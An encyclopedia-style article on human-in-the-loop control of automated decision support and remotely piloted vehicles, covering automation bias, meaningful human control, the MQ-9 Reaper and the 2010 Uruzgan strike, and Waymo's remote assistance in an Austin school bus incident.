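# Human-in-the-loop control of AI decision support and remotely piloted vehicles

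## What it means to keep a human in the loop

A system has a human in the loop when it cannot take a given action until a person orders or approves it. The loop is the cycle that every controller repeats: sense the situation, interpret it, choose a response, carry it out, sense again. Armed forces, hospitals, insurers, welfare agencies, courts and airports use software for much of that cycle and leave part of it, usually the choice, to a person. Much of this software is decision support, which means that it gives a score, ranking, alert or recommendation to someone with formal authority to decide. (Engineers also speak of a human in the loop when a live pilot flies a simulator, or when people label data to train a model. Those are separate subjects.)

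Organisations keep a human in the loop in the hope that the person will catch the machine's mistakes and that somebody will be answerable for the result. They can easily end up with someone who is answerable but catches no mistakes. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. They would judge oversight by whether harms become less likely and less severe, a standard that a signature alone does not meet.

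### In, on and out of the loop

The software on an armed drone patrolling above a road might label a parked truck a probable rocket launcher. With a human in the loop, the drone sends the picture and the label to an operator and keeps circling until the operator orders a strike. With a human on the loop, the drone notifies the operator that it will fire in twenty seconds, and it fires unless the operator stops it. In a fully automated design, which writers on weapons call "out of the loop", the drone fires on its own classification and nobody can intervene in that attack. People still wrote the software and chose the road, but nobody made a decision about this truck. Bonnie Docherty set out this three-way division for weapons in a 2012 report for Human Rights Watch.

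With a human in the loop, the machine acts only if the person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless the person vetoes the action. Suppose a drone has targeted a truck and the operator does not respond because the data link has dropped, another alert needs attention, or the operator cannot tell what the truck is. The drone will destroy the truck if the operator is on the loop, but not if the operator is in the loop.

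Requiring approval is the cautious choice for firing a weapon, but not when waiting is dangerous. If the same drone detects a power line two seconds ahead, waiting for approval means hitting the wire. In *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) argued that when a failure develops within a few seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable, whatever it costs to build. If engineers cannot achieve that, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the process. So it can make sense for one aircraft to swerve without approval but need an order before it fires.

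### Automating one step and leaving another

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people control distant underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. They proposed a ten-level scale of automation, whereas engineers had tended to describe a system as either automated or not. In the version later writers usually quote, the computer gives no help at level 1, lists the options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action. From level 7 the computer acts without waiting for the person, then informs them always (level 7), on request (level 8) or only if its own rules call for it (level 9). At level 10 it ignores the person entirely.

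Approval and veto are only one step apart on this scale, which understates how much the difference matters to the people in the truck. A larger limitation is that the scale gives one number to a system that does several different things. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens addressed this in 2000 by dividing the work into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, carrying it out), each with its own level of automation. The patrolling drone searches the road and labels what it finds without human help, but it only recommends an action. Once the operator approves, the missile steers itself. A different design could have an analyst watch raw video and pick out the truck, then let the drone plan and fly the attack alone.

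Both designs have a human in the loop for the strike, but they fail in different ways. When the software does the searching, the operator sees only what it flags, so a real launcher that it fails to recognise never appears on the screen. The operator can reject items the software has flagged but can't add ones it missed, so the stages before the decision can matter more than the decision.

### Automation bias

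Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output and to discount, or not look for, evidence against it. It can lead an operator to follow wrong advice (a commission error), such as by approving the strike although the video shows a crane on the truck bed. It can also lead an operator to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it (an omission error), as when the operator lets a launcher pass because no box appears around it in the video.

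Following a reliable machine's advice is usually sensible. If the machine is right 95 times in 100 and the reviewer has no information beyond what the machine uses, approving everything is the best available policy. Automation bias is treating the advice as a reason to stop looking when other evidence is available. A reviewer may never check the other instruments, may check them and explain the conflict away, or may look at the contradicting reading without taking it in.

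Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested this with a simulated flight task. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers took part, half of them with a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. The students who flew without it did better than those who had it. The project's report to NASA, *Automation*, compared the same events with and without the aid and traced the omission errors to the aid's presence, which rules out a general human tendency towards complacency as the cause. It also found that the aid modestly improved performance on the events where it did not fail. Students on a basic simulator differ greatly from airline crews, and the experiment does not settle whether such an aid is worth having overall, which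 depends on how often it fails and how bad the failures are. It does show that people monitor less carefully when a machine is also monitoring, so adding a machine is not equivalent to adding a second independent observer.

Explanations from an AI can make people more willing to accept its answer whether it is right or wrong, according to experiments reviewed in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026). People regained the ability to tell the difference when they had something they could check for themselves, such as a source or an inconsistency. A second camera angle may therefore help the drone operator more than a sentence about why the truck resembles a launcher.

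### Bainbridge's argument about monitoring

Before the experiments on automation bias, Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made a more general argument about the work automation leaves for people. Bainbridge argued that a designer who regards the operator as unreliable tries to remove them by automating everything that can be automated. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

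People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge, drawing on wartime and post-war research on vigilance, reported that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm has stopped working. Managers can make the operator keep a written log, but people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. Automation can also hide a developing fault. For example, a controller that keeps correcting for a slow leak holds the readings steady until it can correct no further.

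Taking over is no easier, because manual skill fades without use. An expert operator who has spent years monitoring may have become inexperienced at manual control, and takeover is likely to come when conditions are abnormal and require more skill than usual. Knowledge of the current situation also takes time to build, and an operator summoned by an alarm can't prepare in advance. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants, by contrast, might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

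Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for a person to monitor a computer that makes better decisions than they do. Companies install such a computer because it decides faster than an operator, weighs more factors and applies more exact criteria. For the same reasons, the operator cannot check in real time whether its decisions are correct, only whether they look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make a decision, it is a poor standard for approving one. Bainbridge's solution was to have the computer decide by methods, and at a speed, that a person can follow, even where this is technically less efficient. She also cited a study by Ephrath in which performance fell with computer help because operators kept making the decisions themselves and had to check the computer's as well.

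Bainbridge was writing about people on the loop, who watch a running process. An approver in the loop has one advantage, because the system presents each case and waits for an answer. But if nearly all the recommendations are right, the approver is also watching for a rare event. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend her point to the usual remedies, arguing that training, procedures and redesign can each, like automation, worsen the problem it was meant to reduce.

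### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners and diplomats debating autonomous weapons asked for "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what the phrase required. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* argues that the military habit of placing an operator somewhere in the "kill chain" is too loose a standard, because that operator typically has little time, incomplete information and a display that can bias the decision.

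Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, built their answer on a theory of free will, Fischer and Ravizza's account of "guidance control", which holds that people can be responsible for what they do even if their actions have ordinary causes. Being in the loop, they argue, is not enough. The person may control one part of the causal chain while a morally weightier part lies out of reach, or may lack the information and options to do more than press a button by reflex when a light comes on. They set two necessary conditions:

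- **Tracking.** The system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- **Tracing.** It must always be possible to trace an outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who properly understood what the system could do and what its use meant morally.

Suppose an ambulance crew is working beside the truck, which is a strong reason not to fire. If the software cannot detect the crew and the operator's screen crops them out, the drone fails the tracking condition, even though a human pressed the button. Suppose also that the developers knew their classifier performed badly in snow but not where the drone would fly, while the operator knew it was snowing but nothing about the classifier. The drone then fails the tracing condition, because nobody knew both facts.

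Neither condition requires a human to operate the system directly, and people disagree about whether that is acceptable. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* argues that control depends less on direct operation than on how closely a system's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons and goals. A machine that acts alone could therefore, in principle, be under meaningful human control. O'Connell and Asaro, whose views Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report, reject this for weapons and insist on a human decision close in time to each attack. Roorda thinks that careful planning under NATO's existing targeting procedures can be enough. The dispute is over whether decisions about plans and designs can replace a decision about a particular target. They can do so only if the machine is able to detect things that would have changed the planners' minds, such as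 an ambulance that arrives after the plan is made.

### What a reviewer adds, in numbers

Counting can show whether a particular reviewer improves matters. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 950 are right and 50 (5%) are wrong. A reviewer who rejects 30% of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones catches 15 errors, lets 35 through, and rejects 19 good recommendations. The reviewer rejects 34 recommendations in all and approves 96.6%.

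A perfect reviewer, who rejected only the 50 wrong recommendations, would approve 95%. An approval rate of 96.6% is therefore not enough to show rubber-stamping, which means approving without a check that could have led to refusal. The table also includes two reviewers who ignore the cases and refuse a fixed share at random, and one who approves everything.

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Errors passed | Good advice lost | Approval rate |
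|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects 30% of wrong, 2% of right | 15 | 35 | 19 | 96.6% |
| Perfect | 50 | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| Refuses 3.4% at random | 1.7 | 48.3 | 32.3 | 96.6% |
| Refuses 5% at random | 2.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 95% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 50 | 0 | 100% |

(The random reviewers' figures are averages.) A perfect reviewer and one who decides at random can have the same approval rate. If the machine is known to err, a rate of exactly 100% over many cases would suggest that the reviewer is missing errors, but any lower rate is very little evidence of how well the person reviews. The number of overrides, the decisions in which a person departs from the machine's recommendation, is equally uninformative on its own.

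What matters is whether the refusals fall on the right cases. Write *e* for the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* for the share of wrong ones that the reviewer rejects, and *f* for the share of right ones that the reviewer rejects. Among rejected recommendations, the share that was really wrong is

*ec* / (*ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*).

A refusal is evidence of an error only if this share is larger than *e*, the error rate across all cases. This simplifies to *c* > *f*, meaning that the reviewer must reject wrong advice at a higher rate than right advice. In the example, 15 of the 34 refusals caught real errors, or 44%, compared with an error rate of 5% across all cases, and the error rate among approved cases falls from 5% to 3.6%. If *c* equals *f*, as with the dice, approved and refused cases both have the original 5% error rate. If *c* is smaller than *f*, the approved cases have a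 higher error rate than the full set had before review.

Even an informative reviewer can do net harm. Here the reviewer prevents 15 errors but rejects 19 good recommendations, so the review is worthwhile only if an error is at least 1.27 times as harmful as losing a good recommendation (19 divided by 15), leaving aside the reviewer's time. If the machine improves until only 1% of its advice is wrong, and the reviewer's two rejection rates stay the same, the reviewer catches 3 errors and rejects about 20 good recommendations. An error must then be at least 6.6 times as harmful. Better machines therefore make the same human check harder to justify. Bainbridge's argument suggests that the check will also get worse, because people look less carefully when errors are rare.

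The ordinary records of such a system contain 966 approvals and 34 refusals but don't show which approvals were mistakes, so nobody can calculate *c* and *f* from them. To estimate *c* and *f*, someone has to independently determine the right answer for a sample of approved and rejected cases, or insert cases with a known answer, as airports do with baggage screeners.

The words "a human makes the final decision", on which some consequences in European law depend, mean little until we know more about the job. We need to know what happens if the person does nothing, what they can see that the machine did not select or supply, how long they have for each case, and how many cases are waiting. We also need to know whether overruling the machine brings them extra paperwork, a missed quota, or blame if the machine turns out to have been right, and whether anyone measures how many errors they catch.

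## The Reaper drone: piloting and firing from a distance

The MQ-9 Reaper is an American military aircraft with nobody aboard. It carries cameras and laser-guided missiles and can watch one place for many hours. Its smaller predecessor, the MQ-1 Predator, which the US Air Force retired in 2018, worked in much the same way. The basic crew is two people at a ground control station. Creech Air Force Base's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* lists a pilot, who controls the aircraft and commands the mission, and an enlisted crew member, who operates the sensors. This is remote piloting, in which a person outside a vehicle directly controls its movement over a data link.

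### Links, delay and landing

In 2010, a crew at Creech in Nevada could fly a Predator over Afghanistan. According to *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, on the geographer Derek Gregory's blog Geographical Imaginations, their commands went by fibre-optic cable across the United States and under the Atlantic to Ramstein in Germany, then by satellite to the aircraft. The video also came back by satellite and cable.

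Latency is the delay between an event at the vehicle and its appearance to the operator, or between a command and its effect. A signal relayed by a geostationary satellite travels about 72,000 kilometres up and down, which takes a quarter of a second. Cables, video encoding and the equipment at each end add to the delay. Wikipedia's *General Atomics MQ-9 Reaper* gives 1.2 seconds for a command to reach the aircraft, during which an aircraft flying at 50 metres a second covers 60 metres. The pilot must then wait for the video to return before seeing the command's effect.

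The satellite delay hardly matters at altitude, where the autopilot holds height and heading and follows a stored route, but near a runway a pilot may be correcting a drift that has already reversed. The Air Force therefore used two crews. One crew at the airfield took off and landed by hand over a direct radio link, which needs a clear line of sight to the aircraft but has very little delay. After takeoff, that crew handed the aircraft to the crew in the United States. Creech Air Force Base's *SLR* gives the satellite delay as the reason for the direct link.

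Automatic landing means that pilots no longer need quick manual reactions to land a Reaper. Air Force Reserve Command's *MQ-9 Agile Combat Employment* reports that in July 2021 a test squadron controlled a Reaper by satellite from Nevada and showed that it could land at an airfield without the usual local crew. The autopilot can now handle both takeoff and landing, but still requires a human crew to ensure safety of flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*. The magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper* adds that one operator can control up to three Reapers. The crew still controls weapon release, even though route following and landing are automated.

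When the link fails, nobody can fly the aircraft, so its designers and crew have to decide in advance what it will do. A Predator or Reaper follows a stored route while the crew can try to reconnect, and eventually heads for a place where it can be recovered, without picking targets in the meantime.

Losing a control link partially can be worse than losing it completely. In *The unseen hand*, Marchbank describes the August 2021 crash of an RQ-4B Global Hawk, a larger surveillance drone, after the workstation controlling it locked up. The aircraft was programmed to return to base if this happened, but the pilot did not cut the ground link. It arrived too high, missed the runway and flew into the ground. Air Force investigators concluded that it would have made a normal approach if the pilot had cut the link. The pilot had to recognise the need to do so from a frozen screen. Alan Hobbs, a human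 factors researcher, told Marchbank that remote pilots also lack cues that pilots get on board, such as the feel of turbulence or the smell of smoke.

### The Uruzgan strike: what the crew saw

On 21 February 2010 two US Army helicopters attacked three vehicles carrying more than 30 civilians through the mountains of southern Afghanistan. A Predator crew at Creech had been following the vehicles for over three hours. People interpreted the video, passed on their interpretations and approved the attack. No software had recommended the vehicles as a target, so the case shows how human judgement can fail even when no AI advice is involved. Major General Timothy McHale investigated for the US military, and his file of about 2,000 pages includes interviews and a transcript of the crew's conversation.

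A US Special Forces team landed at the village of Khod at 3 a.m. with 30 Afghan soldiers and police to look for a Taliban explosives factory. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) recounts that intercepted radio calls suggested insurgents were preparing to attack them. An AC-130 gunship, a large armed aircraft, spotted vehicles heading towards the village. Its crew wanted to attack, but the rules of engagement required "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate. The crew could not verify that the vehicles were hostile, so they held their fire.

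The gunship left at 05:34, short of fuel, and the Predator crew became the main source of information about the vehicles. The crew spoke by radio to an air controller in Khod, who was with the ground commander. Neither could see the vehicles. Video analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same video as the crew but could only type messages to Creech and to a command post at Kandahar. Their assessments reached the ground commander only if the Predator crew passed them on.

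The table compares the two, based on the reconstruction in Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* and, for the helicopters, McHale's report as quoted in Drone Wars UK's *Drones and the 'propensity to kinetic action'* (2012).

| Time | Screeners' assessment | What the Predator crew passed on |
|---|---|---|
| 05:36 to 05:38 | One child, then two children, near a vehicle | Two "possible" children |
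| 07:10 | Vehicles leaving the area, and too far from the troops to be outflanking them | Nothing of this assessment |
| After 07:30 | 21 men of military age, no women, two possible children | The same, then "early teens", then one adolescent |
| Handover to the helicopters | One adolescent, by their last revision | No mention of adolescents |

The crew swore when the first report of a child came in, and the pilot asked why the screeners were so quick to identify children and so slow to identify rifles. When the controller asked whether the children were toddlers or teenagers, the sensor operator suggested an age without consulting the screeners. The screeners later agreed with that age and reduced the number of children to one. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

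The screeners were sometimes wrong too. They had reported possible weapons and had not seen the women aboard. If the crew had relayed every word, the ground commander would still have received a partly false account, but one that conveyed more doubt.

The crew had stopped treating any observation as evidence of innocence. When they saw no rifles, they assumed the men were hiding them in their clothes. When the passengers got out to pray at dawn, the crew took this as a sign that they were Taliban. Shortly before 07:00 two fighter jets flew over and the vehicles turned west, away from Khod. The controller and the crew considered whether the convoy was fleeing or circling round to attack from the side. The pilot admitted he could not tell, but as the morning went on they came to favour the second explanation. An investigator later asked the controller whether the convoy could have done anything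 to prevent the attack. He replied that it could have "travelled north", but the travellers did not know that their direction was being treated as evidence of their intent.

### Who approved it, and who could have refused

The ground commander approved the strike on his own authority. He had waited for hours, and McHale praised his patience. But by about 08:00 he had intercepted messages about fighters linking up, and reports that women and children were leaving nearby villages, which he took as a sign of an imminent attack. He thought the vehicles could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes, though one of the helicopter pilots later estimated about three hours.

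At Kandahar, officers who could see the same video had reached a different conclusion. A military lawyer, called in around 08:00, asked for the distance between the vehicles and the troops, which a colleague measured as 12.8 kilometres. He advised that nothing in the video showed a hostile act or hostile intent and recommended a show of force, although he also later told investigators that the vehicles had met the definition of an imminent threat throughout. A colonel at Bagram telephoned to press for a strike, wrongly believing that the vehicles were still approaching Khod. The Kandahar staff nevertheless decided to use helicopters to stop and search the vehicles.

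The ground commander never heard about that plan. His team had probably switched off its satellite equipment to save batteries, so Kandahar would have had to message the Predator crew, who would then radio the controller to ask the commander to turn on his satellite phone. The commander insisted that he told Kandahar between 08:20 and 08:30 that he was about to clear the attack, but the officer on duty there insisted that he would have stopped it had he known. The investigators could not settle the matter because the message records available to them ended at 06:50.

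The helicopter crews had a different misunderstanding. The ground commander had asked for aircraft as a precaution, using an informal label derived from "troops in contact", the call for help when soldiers are under fire. By the time the request reached the helicopter base, it had become an ordinary "troops in contact" call, so the crews took off believing they were joining a live battle.

They attacked at 08:46. They stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggested women and children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). The Predator did not fire. Nobody found any weapons. McHale counted 15 or 16 dead and 12 wounded, but village elders named 23 dead, including boys aged three and four. The US Army made 23 compensation payments for people killed.

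McHale placed much of the blame on the Predator crew, who in his view were biased towards using force and had skewed their reports. The helicopter pilots told him they would have sought higher clearance if they had known adolescents were present. He also blamed the command posts. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports that the posts failed to give the ground commander evidence that the vehicles were not a threat, and that four officers were reprimanded and two more admonished.

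The crew's commanding officer objected that the controller on the ground had been leaning towards a strike before his crew arrived. The transcript partly supports him, because the gunship, the controller and the intercepted calls had already presented the vehicles as attackers. Geographical Imaginations finds merit in both accounts, since the crew inherited this story and then strengthened it. The pilot said that treating the vehicles as a possible attack was the "conservative" call because it protected the soldiers. A reviewer who sees only one kind of error as dangerous will sincerely resolve every doubt in the same direction.

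McHale found no breach of the laws of war or the rules of engagement, which allowed force against an "imminent" threat and specified that imminent did not have to mean immediate. Holder argues that the strike went wrong because the participants worked at finding the weapons, adult men and tactical movements that would make it lawful under these rules, and never seriously asked whether the passengers were insurgents at all. Holder concedes that one incident cannot establish how common this is. Investigators also opened the case because people had died, so it cannot show how often the same chain of people correctly holds back. But the gunship's restraint at 5 a.m. makes Holder's reading persuasive, because between then and 8:46 a.m. people became more confident even though the rule had not changed and no one had found better evidence.

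Many people were involved in this decision, and several of them doubted the target, but their doubts did not reach the ground commander, whose approval was required. A direct line to the commander from the screeners and the lawyer might have saved the passengers. Adding another approver at Creech would have helped little.

### Adding imperfect advice

If software had labelled the vehicles and warned of threats, the crew would have had to judge when to believe it, which depends partly on how the software tends to fail. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) tested this on a simpler task in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*. Sixty-eight participants monitored simulated drones with an aid that warned of collisions. The aid tended either to miss real conflicts or to raise false alarms.

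Researchers distinguish two kinds of dependence, compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which means not intervening when it stays silent. Participants complied more with the aid that missed conflicts, because its alarms were usually correct, and relied more on the aid that gave false alarms, because its silence usually meant there was no conflict. Jackson and colleagues had made the two kinds of error equally noticeable, and participants' trust ratings fell by similar amounts with both.

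So two operators can report the same loss of trust and behave quite differently. A commander could not tell from a trust questionnaire whether the crew had begun to ignore warnings or to check the screen themselves when there was no warning. The behaviour in the experiment is fairly sensible, unlike automation bias. But tuning a warning system to miss nothing usually produces more false alarms, which make operators slower to act on true ones. A collision task also has a definite right answer, and participants can learn from their mistakes within minutes, advantages that a crew watching a truck in Uruzgan did not have.

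### When the link is jammed

The Reaper is suited to airspace that the enemy cannot contest. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that at least seven were lost in combat against the Houthis in 2025 and about a dozen over Iran, and that the Air Force wants sturdier satellite links and possibly more autonomy. Enemies can also attack the link. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio signals that carry video and commands to small attack drones. The video often fails in the last few hundred metres, when the drone is low, close to the enemy's jammers, and most needs steering.

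One remedy is to unspool a fibre-optic cable behind the drone. The cable keeps the pilot in control to the end, but it limits range and can snag. Another is onboard terminal guidance. The pilot flies the drone until the target is visible, then marks it on the video. Software stores the appearance of the marked patch, finds it again in each frame and steers to keep it in the centre. The drone can then finish the attack without a link to the pilot.

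A person still picks the target, so a human is in the loop for that choice. After that, the pilot can break off the attack only while the radio link lasts, and only if the drone accepts an abort command. Once jamming cuts the link, the decision is irrevocable. Because the guidance is designed for that situation, a prudent pilot has to treat marking the target as final. A drone that covers the last 500 metres at 25 metres a second flies for 20 seconds after the pilot marks the target, which is long enough for someone to climb out of a vehicle.

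A Reaper crew has slightly more control after firing, because its laser-guided missile follows a spot of laser light that the sensor operator holds on the target. For part of the missile's flight, the crew can still move the spot, and therefore the missile, to somewhere harmless. The helicopter crews in Uruzgan stopped shooting when they saw the clothing. A tracker that only matches the image of a truck cannot use that information, so it fails Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition.

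Stronger jamming cuts the link farther from the target, so the pilot has to approve the strike knowing less about what the drone will hit. If the link fails 500 metres out, the pilot can wait for a fairly clear view before marking the target. At two kilometres, the pilot has to either mark a few dark pixels or let the drone search an area and select a target. A pilot who lets the drone search approves a place and a type of target without ever seeing the vehicle that the drone hits.

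## Waymo's remote assistants and the Austin school bus

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs a taxi service with nobody in the driver's seat. Software drives the car, unlike a Reaper drone, which a remote crew flies. When the software cannot interpret a scene confidently, it can send a question to a person in an office hundreds or thousands of miles away, who replies with an answer or suggestion. This is called remote assistance. In Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus, sent a question about the bus's signals, received a wrong answer and drove past.

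### How a car gets help

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven self-driving companies how they use remote workers. He published their replies together, beginning with Interiano (2026), in *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information*, from a company that makes driverless trucks. Waymo's reply describes a process that comes down to four steps:

1. The software finds a scene ambiguous and sends a request, along with images from the car. It may do this even when it could carry on confidently, as an extra check.
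2. A dispatch system passes the request to a free agent with a certificate for that type of task.
3. The agent answers the question or suggests a path, for example around an obstacle.
4. The software compares the suggestion with what its sensors detect, then uses it, delays it or rejects it.

An exchange usually lasts seconds, and the agent then waits for a request from any other car. Agents do not watch particular vehicles. Waymo cites a case in which an agent suggested a route, but the car held back because it had detected a cyclist about to cross that route.

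Waymo's software goes on making decisions while it waits for an agent to answer, so the answer is neither an approval nor a veto. Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent answers. May Mobility, a smaller company, comes closer to having a human in the loop, because its agents can approve manoeuvres outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour. Motional's cars stop and propose a plan, which an agent can approve or replace with another, such as two lane changes to get round a blocked pick-up area.

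As the software improves, remote assistants get different questions. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and make up about 6% now, because its cars have got better at changing lanes. Bainbridge's operators were likewise left with the tasks that had not yet been automated.

An agent can't correct a mistake unless the software detects that it may be making one. Waymo recalled its software in November 2026 because of problems with closed freeway lanes and with junctions where police direct traffic by hand. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* describes one car that tried to pass a police vehicle as it weaved across a California freeway to slow the traffic behind it. If the software misreads such a scene with high confidence, nothing triggers a request to an agent.

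### Remote driving and safety drivers

Remote driving is remote piloting applied to a car. Tesla told Markey that its operators may do this as a last resort, to move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. They can take over only at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits them to 10 mph. Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has a tool that lets a specialist prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, at a fixed steering angle, to get off a fast road. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. The specialist would decide when the car moves, even though Waymo doesn't count this as driving, so the boundary between assistance and driving is less clear than the company's wording suggests.

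A safety driver sits in the car, watches the road and can brake at once. Motional's vehicles typically run with this in-person supervision, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on the companies' replies.

| Arrangement | Who drives | Who has to notice a problem | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | Software | Software | The car carries on, waits or pulls over |
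| Remote driving | Distant person | Distant person | The car has to stop itself |
| Safety driver | Software, until the driver takes over | Driver on board | The car does what the software chose |

### Seventy agents and three thousand cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. This is not the ratio for cars in service, because the fleet count includes cars at chargers, in workshops and in depots, and the agent count includes a team that deals with collisions, police and towing.

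Waymo treats its ratio of cars to agents as a trade secret, but its mileage allows a rough estimate. Four million miles a week is about 24,000 miles an hour. If the cars average 15 mph, about 1,600 are moving at a typical moment, or 23 per agent, with more at busy times and fewer at night.

Even an exact ratio of agents to cars would not measure how much the cars rely on people, which depends on how often they send requests. If each request took an agent 20 seconds, 70 agents could answer 12,600 an hour, or one for every two miles the fleet drives, but they could also be idle most of the time. Waymo says requests per mile have fallen but does not give the number.

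Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. The table converts these delays into distance travelled, assuming the same delay in each direction and an illustrative five seconds for a person to look and answer.

| Delay | Distance at 10 mph | Distance at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 150 ms (one way, US) | 0.7 m | 2.0 m |
| 250 ms (one way, abroad) | 1.1 m | 3.4 m |
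| 300 ms (there and back, US) | 1.3 m | 4.0 m |
| 500 ms (there and back, abroad) | 2.2 m | 6.7 m |
| 5 seconds | 22 m | 67 m |

If someone abroad were steering the car remotely at 30 mph, it would travel nearly seven metres, more than the length of most cars, before they saw it respond to a command. The satellite delay to a Reaper is longer, but a Reaper at altitude has more room. Network delay matters much less for remote assistance, because the person's thinking time is far longer. A moving car can wait five seconds for help only because the software keeps driving and braking in the meantime. A stationary car covers no distance while it waits, although the scene in front of it can still change.

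### What happened on East Oltorf Street

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate. At about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning, a westbound school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up children. The street has two lanes in each direction, a turning lane and no central divider. The bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required other drivers to stop.

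An empty Waymo, heading east, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three vehicles then passed the bus in the westbound lane. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle, heading east, passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. Six vehicles, five of them ordinary passenger vehicles, had now passed the bus illegally, but there was no crash.

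The software responded correctly at first, but the remote assistant's answer reversed that response. In the earlier calculation, this error counts toward *f*, the rate at which a reviewer rejects good advice.

The NTSB has not published what the agent saw or how long the agent took to respond. In his report, Markey asks whether the agent lacked an American driving licence or received outdated images over a slow link. Neither explanation fits well. Waymo requires all its agents to have driving licences, and those with foreign licences work in the Philippines. The bus's signals were on long enough for the Waymo to stop and four other vehicles to go by, while the usual transmission delay to an American centre is less than a fifth of a second.

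The wording of the question may have contributed to the wrong answer. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, and "No" could be an answer to either. Waymo also measures agents on both correctness and handling time, so they have a reason to answer quickly. The wrong "no" sent an empty car past children boarding a bus, whereas a wrong "yes" would have kept it waiting a little longer. Waymo could treat the two answers differently, for instance by requiring a second agent to agree before a car passes a bus it has already stopped for.

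### Can the car reject bad advice?

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. Zoox, a robotaxi company, wrote that its cars would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality, even if the agent's picture was out of date. Waymo wrote that it designs its software to reject unsafe paths and tests this in every release.

The assurance is believable when the software has its own evidence against the advice. If an agent suggests a path through a cyclist, the sensors can detect the cyclist. In Austin the software had requested help with the fact it was uncertain about, so it had much less basis for rejecting the agent's answer. Keeping the car waiting would have taken a fixed rule rather than a check against what the software had confidently detected.

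The companies also argue in their defence that the car continues to avoid collisions whatever an agent tells it. Waymo made a similar point about earlier school bus incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety regulator. It noted that the sensors that detect pedestrians were working fully while the cars drove past the buses. Good sensors do reduce the danger by shortening the reaction time, but the car still needs distance to brake. Drivers have to stop for school buses because a child can run out from behind one too late for anybody to brake.

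Markey had also asked for details of any crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Motional replied that it had none. Waymo, writing five weeks after the Austin incident, withheld the information as confidential. It pointed to a 2025 audit by TÜV SÜD, a certification company, which found that Waymo's remote assistance followed industry best practice. The audit covered training and procedures, and whether the agents' work counted as assistance or as driving. Waymo has not published how often agents give wrong answers, the figure that would show whether consulting them makes the cars safer.

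### A software fault before the human one

Waymo's cars had already been passing school buses without bad advice from a person. According to the recall filing, the software included a feature that kept cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release Waymo deployed widely in September 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped or slowed for a school bus, calculated that they might be in its way, and drove on to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 resulting citations and no collisions. It installed a correction between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December.

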